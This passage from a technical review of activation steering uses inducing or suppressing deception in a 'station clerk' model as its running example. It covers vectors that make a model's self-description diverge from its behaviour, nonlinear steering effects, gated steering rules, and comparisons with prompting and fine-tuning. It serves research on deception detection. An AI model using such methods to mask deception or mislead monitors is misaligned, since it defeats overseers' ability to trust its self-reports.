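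β sets the share of the self-report vector, from 0.3 to 0.7, and the researchers rescaled the combined vector before using it. With a plus sign, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases, and with a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69–89%, depending on the model. The researchers could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

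If deception works like risk-taking, a vector built from descriptions of dishonest people might make the station clerk admit to being a liar while still giving travellers the right time. Asking a steered model whether it is honest would then be a poor test of the vector. The risk-taking result may not carry over, since the gambling tasks involved single decisions and no conversation. But the honesty vector that changed how impostors played Among Us came from the model's own answers, which fits the finding that vectors based on what the model did affected behaviour most.

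### One direction with several effects

The problems so far are compatible with the idea that steering further along a direction produces more of the same effect. This idea rests on assumptions that Chris Olah called "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition". *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives two counterexamples to these assumptions.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single direction that steers a model for four tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Only the length of the added vector determines the task, and at each of the four lengths the model shows one of the behaviours and not the others.

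In the second experiment, Hewitt trains two vectors, each of which steers the model towards a different task. With both vectors added together, the model does neither task and instead shows a third, unrelated behaviour. This goes further than the difficulties reported in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, where van der Weij and colleagues (2024) largely failed to merge vectors for several behaviours into one and expected the combined behaviours to weaken each other.

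Such results are possible because the later layers do more than pass the added vector along. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an earlier note by Hewitt, explains that adding a vector at one layer changes the updates that all later layers compute. Those updates depend nonlinearly on the activation, mainly through the MLPs and normalisation.

A tiny invented network shows how this works. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) before steering, and the next layer computes three effects from its two numbers, x and y. Like a typical MLP, it replaces negative results with zero:

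- A = max(0, x − y)
- B = max(0, y − x)
- C = max(0, x + y − 1)

Let v₁ be (1, 0) and v₂ be (0, 1). The results are:

| Vector added | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 × v₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Alone, v₁ produces only A and v₂ produces only B, but their sum produces only C. Doubling v₁ strengthens A and also switches on C. A real model has thousands of such units in every layer, so training can find directions with much stranger behaviour.

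One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. They were found by using gradient descent to search for these odd properties, whereas a mean difference comes from the model's activations on ordinary text. The experiments might therefore show only that a targeted search can find strange inputs.

Hewitt sees no good reason to regard mean differences, or directions from sparse autoencoders, as more natural than trained vectors. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and trained vectors tend to steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that this may be possible.

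Some evidence suggests that ordinary steering vectors aren't especially natural. If they represented concepts, breaking them down into sparse autoencoder features should reveal the feature for the matching concept. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* for 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance. However, the autoencoder may also be at fault, since its features don't necessarily match the concepts the model uses.

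Hewitt's reply shows convincingly that scaling and addition can fail in a language model, but its two constructed examples don't establish how often this happens. They also don't show that a typical mean-difference vector changes its meaning as the coefficient grows, and Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may be truly linear. In most of the coefficient sweeps described earlier, the intended effect grew smoothly before it levelled off or declined. But those sweeps usually measured only the intended concept, so they could have missed new behaviour that appeared at higher coefficients. A test of a deception vector at α = 1 is therefore weak evidence about its effect at α = 3.

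### Finding the cause

A researcher can separate these problems with scores for individual prompts, tests of other traits and a sweep of coefficients. All three can come from a single set of runs:

1. Choose about 100 new prompts and steer each at several coefficients, both positive and negative.
2. Score the intended behaviour for every prompt and coefficient, and fit a line for each prompt to show how fast its score changes.
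3. At the same coefficients, test traits that shouldn't change. For deception, these could include honest mistakes, sycophancy, political views and what the model says about its own honesty.
4. Repeat the measurements with several random vectors of equal length.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, recommends measuring side effects on capability with very small versions of popular benchmarks and with perplexity on high-quality text. These tests take little enough compute to run at every steering coefficient.

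The experiments above suggest what each problem would look like:

| Problem | Scores for individual prompts | Other traits | Coefficient sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect depends on the prompt | Rise on some prompts, fall on others | Little consistent change | Each prompt moves steadily in its own direction |
| Harmful sharp component | Rise on some prompts, fall on others | May change erratically | Improves when the researcher removes the sharp directions |
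| Entanglement | Rise on most prompts | One or more change consistently | The intended and unintended changes grow together |
| Nonlinearity | Similar across prompts at any one coefficient | Different traits change at different coefficients | One effect fades or a new one appears as the strength increases |

The first two rows are hard to distinguish by their scores alone. The researcher can remove the sharp directions and score the same prompts again. If the scores still fall on many prompts, the researcher can then check how closely the contrast pairs agree in direction. Low agreement would be a reason to split the pairs into groups, such as outright lies and misleading true statements, and compute a vector for each.

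Suppose the station clerk's deception score rises from 10 to 40 as α goes from 0 to 2, while its score for flattering travellers rises from 15 to 35. If both rise gradually, the vector probably contains flattery as well as deception, and lowering α would reduce both. If flattery stays at 15 until α = 1.5 and then jumps, the researcher may be able to avoid the increase by keeping α below 1.5.

Changing the steering coefficient may change the clerk's answers about its own honesty without changing the times it gives to travellers. In that case, the remedy is to build a new vector from occasions when the model actually misled someone, because a larger coefficient didn't help in the gambling tasks.

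Researchers need the random vectors to tell anti-steering from noise. Even a vector with no real effect will lower the score on about half of the prompts by chance, so counting every falling score can greatly exaggerate the problem. Researchers should count only the prompts whose scores fall faster than they usually do with random vectors. If the model samples its answers, one answer per prompt is too few for this comparison, and researchers should average several or use the probabilities of fixed answers.

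## Reducing the loss of quality, and when to prompt or fine-tune instead

The simplest way to reduce damage to the text is to lower the coefficient, but this also weakens the intended effect. To try to keep the effect while doing less damage, a researcher can steer fewer tokens, correct the activations after steering them, train the vector instead of averaging activations, or look for a better direction. Sometimes prompting or fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) works better than any of these.

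### Steering only the tokens that need it

Steering with a fixed coefficient shifts every token's activation by the same amount, even if the activation already seems to indicate honesty. The two selective rules in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shift a token's activation only if it lies on the dishonest side of a boundary.

Let u be the steering direction, scaled to length 1. The position of an activation h along this direction is ρ = h · u. The boundary m is the position at which a logistic-regression probe is undecided between honest and dishonest. If ρ is at or above m, neither rule changes the activation. If ρ is below m, the rules are:

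target rule: h′ = h + (s − ρ) × u, where s = μ + α × σ

mirror rule: h′ = h + 2α × (m − ρ) × u

Here μ is the average position of honest answers and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose u = (1, 0), m = 2, μ = 5 and σ = 1, and a token has the activation (−1, 4). Its position is −1, which is below the boundary. With α = 1:

- The target is s = 5 + 1 = 6, so the target rule adds 7 and gives (6, 4).
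- The mirror rule adds 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 and gives (5, 4), which is as far above the boundary as the original was below it.

The rules differ more clearly on tokens that need less correction, or none:

| Position before steering | Fixed push of 6 | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

In practice, the best values of α were far above 1. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues used α = 36 for the target rule and α = 4 for the mirror rule. At α = 4, the mirror rule would move the first token in the table from −1 to 23, well past its mirror image, but the second token only from 1.5 to 5.5.

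The model had instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, as in the earlier experiments, and the researchers steered all tokens. They ran MMLU separately:

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2 | 25 | 88 | 82.2 |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
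| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The mirror rule preserved MMLU scores best but had the weakest effect on both traits. Some of its advantage may therefore come from steering less, and a comparison at equal honesty would be fairer. On Qwen3.6-27B, the selective rules lost much more of the effect on honesty. The honesty score reached 80 with a fixed coefficient, 66 with the target rule and 54 with the mirror rule, while coherence was nearly the same for all three. For compassion on Qwen, the selective rules did better than the fixed coefficient.

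With honesty steering on Llama, the target rule gave an even lower MMLU score than the fixed coefficient did. Herbster and colleagues say this happened because the activations of exam questions lay near or below the honesty boundary. The rule therefore moved many of them all the way to the target, although nothing about the questions was dishonest. The mirror rule uses the same boundary but barely moves activations just below it, which would explain why its score fell less.

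Selective rules also reduced repetition in longer conversations, in which a second copy of the model played the user. Over ten turns with a distressed user, coherence declined with the fixed coefficient but not with the selective rules. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed coefficient, rose less with the target rule, and stayed stable with the mirror rule. In five-turn conversations about a concealed failure, all three methods stayed coherent, but the model reused the most sentences from earlier turns with the fixed coefficient.

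The selective rules also worked over a wider range of layers and coefficients, so a slightly wrong setting did less harm. They took no measurable extra time. Every method took about 61 milliseconds per token, as did generation without steering.

### Training a gate on ordinary text

A boundary learned only from honest and dishonest answers can put ordinary text on either side. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, address this by including neutral text in the training data. They train a probe at each layer to separate texts that show an unwanted behaviour from neutral control texts, then use its output as a gate. For a mean-difference vector, the rule is:

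h′ = h + g × α × v

The gate g is the probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much a token's activation resembles the unwanted behaviour. A token with g = 0.9 is steered at nearly full strength, and one with g = 0.05 is barely steered.

They tested this on toxicity, using 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train the gate. To keep the probe from separating so few examples by chance, they reduced each activation to five numbers with PCA before training. They then chose the strength with the lowest toxicity at which perplexity on Wikipedia rose by no more than 5% and MMLU fell by no more than 3%:

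| Toxicity of the completions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Mean-difference vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same vector with the gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of three earlier conditional methods | 11.4% | 4.6% | 11.1% |

The gate allowed a stronger vector on toxic text without disturbing other text, which made steering more effective within the same quality limits.

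But gating doesn't improve the text that still gets steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas so that they could show examples without printing toxic text. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model wrote about programming with the ungated mean-difference vector and continued the tale with the gated one. Given a story about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated model avoided bananas but wrote that the monkey lives in a text file.

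A gate for deception would also depend on how well a probe can detect deception. In Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, a probe on the last prompt token did little better than guessing, so a gate might not open until the model had already begun to deceive. A gate is more useful for suppressing deception than for producing it, because a researcher who wants an honest model to deceive has to steer text that isn't deceptive yet.

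### Skipping tokens at random

*A Coin Flip Per Token* reduces the number of steered tokens without any detector. It adds the vector to each token with probability p and leaves the other tokens alone:

h′ = h + b × α × v, where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

The vectors came from sparse autoencoder features. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Steering 70% of them kept more than three quarters of the increase in fear and sadness. On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

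These results show that steering every token is often unnecessary, but not that skipping tokens is better than steering all of them more weakly. The main comparison kept the coefficient fixed, so halving p also halved the average steering strength. Separating the two effects would require comparing p = 0.5 with steering every token at a lower coefficient. The best coefficient also rose as p fell, so changing p means searching for the coefficient again.

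In the paper, steering a single block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the prompt, with the same probability, had a smaller effect than steering random tokens. For fear on Llama, steering random tokens with p = 0.5 had about twice the effect of steering the 32-token block. But a block covers few of the tokens in a long text, so this doesn't establish that random positions are particularly good.

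### Correcting the activation after steering

Instead of changing which tokens to steer, a researcher can add the vector as usual and then adjust the result. Norm preservation gives the steered activation its original length:

h′ = (h + αv) × length of h / length of (h + αv)

Restoring the length after ordinary steering does not undo the change in direction, which may be why Aparin and Gaintseva found that it barely changed the results.

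Clamping limits how far an activation can go along a direction. If the limit is c and the activation's position ρ is beyond it, the correction is:

h′ = h + (c − ρ) × u

This is the target rule with the target placed exactly at the boundary, so it moves an activation only as far as necessary. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts a demonstration of a related method, activation capping, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It describes the capped model as better at avoiding harmful and sycophantic answers but doesn't cover the quality of the text.

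There is little evidence on how much these simple corrections help. *A Coin Flip Per Token* uses norm preservation and clamping with all its steering methods, together with a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to repeat words. Its results therefore can't show how much each correction helps. A repetition penalty also lowers repetition scores even if the activations are as unnatural as before, so it can hide a problem.

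More elaborate corrections have stronger evidence behind them. In direct comparisons, moving activations back with a diffusion model and removing the sharp directions from the vector worked better than the alternatives, and steering a few selected attention heads usually did too.

### Training the vector

Researchers can train a steering vector to account for its effect on the model's output, which computing a mean-difference vector doesn't do. Gradient descent adjusts the vector, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the steered model gives the example answers a suitable probability.

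SPLIT, the method that Xu and colleagues based on their analysis of preference and utility, trains on pairs of answers to the same question. With L as the loss of an answer, it minimises:

λ₁ × L(positive) + λ₂ × L(negative) + γ × max(0, θ − [L(negative) − L(positive)])

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The last term adds a penalty until the positive answer's loss is lower than the negative answer's by at least a margin θ. Once the gap reaches that margin, widening it brings no further reward, and training only keeps the answers probable.

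The station clerk's invented losses from the section on incoherent text show how this works. The deceptive answer is the positive one, and λ₁, λ₂, γ and θ are all 1:

| Steering | Loss, deceptive | Loss, honest | Gap | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 0.92 | −2.08 | 3.08 | 7.00 |
| Moderate | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.40 |
| Strong | 3.91 | 5.52 | 1.61 | 0 | 9.43 |

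Strong steering creates the largest preference for deception, but its total loss is higher than with no steering because it makes both answers improbable. Training on this objective would favour moderate steering.

On Gemma-2-9B, training the vector made a large difference. The average AxBench concept score was 0.48 out of 2 without steering, 1.16 with a mean-difference vector and 1.85 with a SPLIT vector. On a test of psychopathic traits, the model gave the intended answer 50% of the time without steering, 53% with the mean-difference vector and 99% with SPLIT.

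Most of this improvement came simply from training the vector. A vector trained only to make the positive answers more probable reached 1.70 on AxBench and 97% on psychopathy. SPLIT scored 0.15 points higher on AxBench and 2 percentage points higher on psychopathy. With only 80 AxBench questions, small differences between trained vectors may be due to chance.

Trained vectors don't always work better than mean-difference vectors. When Nguyen and colleagues steered models to mention the cues behind their answers, the two worked about equally well. Training also doesn't remove the confounds in badly matched contrast pairs.

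A trained vector may also behave unexpectedly at strengths its training didn't cover. Hewitt's direction, which showed four different behaviours, was a trained vector. Hewitt advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations rather than assumptions about how a network treats directions.

### Using a neuron's output vector

Contrast pairs and training both require example texts. Steering directions can also be taken from the model's own neurons, without contrast pairs or training. Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector. At every token, the MLP multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the neuron already works like a steering vector with a coefficient that varies by token.

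In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether these output vectors are useful for steering. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons in open models based on the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. The resulting vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

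Researchers have often avoided neurons because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argues that what a neuron adds is simpler than what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

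For deception, a neuron vector would avoid the confounds that come from contrast pairs, such as the difference between a mechanic and a salesman. But the researcher would first have to find a suitable neuron. Steering with a neuron that appears to represent lying might only add words about lying to the output, so its vector would need the same tests as any other deception vector.

### A case where steering improved the text

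Steering can also improve a model's output if the direction represents the defect. A recent example began as a weight-editing experiment. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, better at mathematics without any training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

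The small model's main problem was repetition. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing, often because it kept writing the same few lines. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs Astra's repair from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had one passage of productive reasoning and one that repeated itself.
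2. It recorded the activations at one layer and took the mean difference, scaled to length 1. This gave a "loop direction", u.
3. It chose two layers, 15 and 19, and changed the output vectors w of their MLP neurons:

w′ = w − α × (u · w) × u

With α = 1, a neuron no longer adds anything along the loop direction. With α = 6, a neuron that used to add 1 unit towards looping adds 5 units away from it.

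Astra tried several versions on batches of training problems:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random direction had little effect, so the improvement depended on the loop direction rather than on disturbing the model. The final edit changed only the neurons that added most to the loop direction on repetitive text. It reduced the share of answers that reached the token limit from 93% to 33%. It also raised accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 21% to 62%, although Astra had set out to improve mathematics.

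In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that this edit is activation steering in another form. Every edited neuron changes only along u, so the edit adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The multiple depends on how active the edited neurons are, which makes the edit a kind of selective steering. Wang and colleagues improved the result further by training a second vector that sets the steering strength at each token.

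Barry got similar results by calculating the strengths directly with a linear program, which finds the best values under a set of limits. Barry aimed for changes that would push repetitive tokens away from the loop direction and leave productive ones alone. Editing only eight neurons per layer gave 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

The two analyses disagree about how much Astra's handwritten examples mattered. Wang and colleagues report that a direction from short synthetic texts was substantially more effective than one from the small model's real answers. In Barry's version, a direction from real answers came close, with 47.8% on MATH-500. The two analyses set the steering strength differently, which may explain the disagreement.

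The edit reduced looping but didn't teach the model any mathematics. Astra couldn't meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The case is therefore good evidence that a mean-difference vector computed from a handful of pairs can repair a specific defect in a model's writing. It might be worth testing whether subtracting a loop direction also prevents the repetition that a strong deception vector produces, but that repetition may have a different cause.

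### Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning

These remedies improve steering, but a researcher also needs to know whether to steer at all. The best-known comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning is AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). According to Herbster and colleagues' summary, both alternatives outperformed steering. The paper's subtitle includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

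Prompting has an advantage on a benchmark like AxBench because the concepts are easy to name in a prompt and the model will usually write about them when asked. A short prompt still scored higher on AxBench concepts in later work with better steering methods, such as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*.

The comparison with fine-tuning depends heavily on how the researcher computes the vector. Xu and colleagues trained three kinds of change with the same objectives. One was a steering vector, and another changed an MLP's output weights directly. The third was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in the weights to a compact form. RePS is an earlier objective that trains on preferences between answers. The scores on Gemma-2-9B are harmonic means of concept, instruction and fluency, out of 2:

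| How the researchers found the change | Steering vector | LoRA | Direct change to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.06 | – | – |
| Training on positive answers | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| RePS | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.62 |

The mean-difference vector did much worse, but the trained vectors nearly matched the weight changes, and with SPLIT the three were almost equal. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the vector did best with every objective. Comparing a mean-difference vector with a fine-tuned model therefore measures the effect of training as much as the effect of steering. Xu and colleagues changed only a small part of the weights directly, so full fine-tuning might still do better.

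In some results, steering does better than prompting. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, random steering outperformed a carefully written prompt in five of six combinations of model and task, all except sadness in Gemma-2-2B. Automatic classifiers scored toxicity and emotion, so this comparison doesn't cover the quality of the text.

Steering has the clearest advantage over prompting when the prompt already pushes the model to deceive. Glover's models, which were ordered to hide a problem, mostly ignored a written request for honesty but usually answered honestly when steered. When nothing opposed the request, as in the role-play test of QwQ-32B, prompting reduced deception more than steering did.

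Fine-tuning may carry over better to new situations. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic*, by Fierro and Roger (2025), applies the idea of a contrast pair to the weights themselves. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another copy to show the opposite, then combines the changes:

new weights = original weights + α × (change in first copy − change in second copy)

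For traits such as sycophancy, this often generalised further than activation steering.

But fine-tuning can also have side effects, as it did in the model trained on risky financial advice, so researchers should test a fine-tuned model for unintended changes as thoroughly as a steered one.

### Choosing a method

A prompt is usually the best starting point, because it takes minutes to write and normally leaves the text fluent. Whether to go further depends on the model and the task:

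- **Access to weights.** Steering is rarely possible with a commercial model behind an API, which leaves prompting and, if the provider offers it, fine-tuning. With an open model, all three are available.
- **A model that ignores instructions.** Small models often follow prompts poorly, and a model under contrary instructions or incentives may ignore a request for honesty. Steering is worth trying in both cases. If the model has to behave this way permanently and there are enough good examples, fine-tuning may be more reliable.
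- **Graded control.** A steering coefficient allows finer adjustment than the wording of a prompt. Weak steering combined with a matching prompt, which worked best in Braun and colleagues' summaries, is a good first choice. If the vector has to be strong, training it or steering selectively may reduce the damage.
- **Tolerance for side effects.** A researcher who wants varied examples of deception to test a detector can discard incoherent answers, so some damage is acceptable. A public assistant has to stay reliable on every request, including those unrelated to honesty. For the assistant, a prompt is the safer choice if it works. Otherwise, a selective rule with a gate trained on ordinary text is preferable to a fixed coefficient, provided that it passes tests on unrelated tasks and long conversations.
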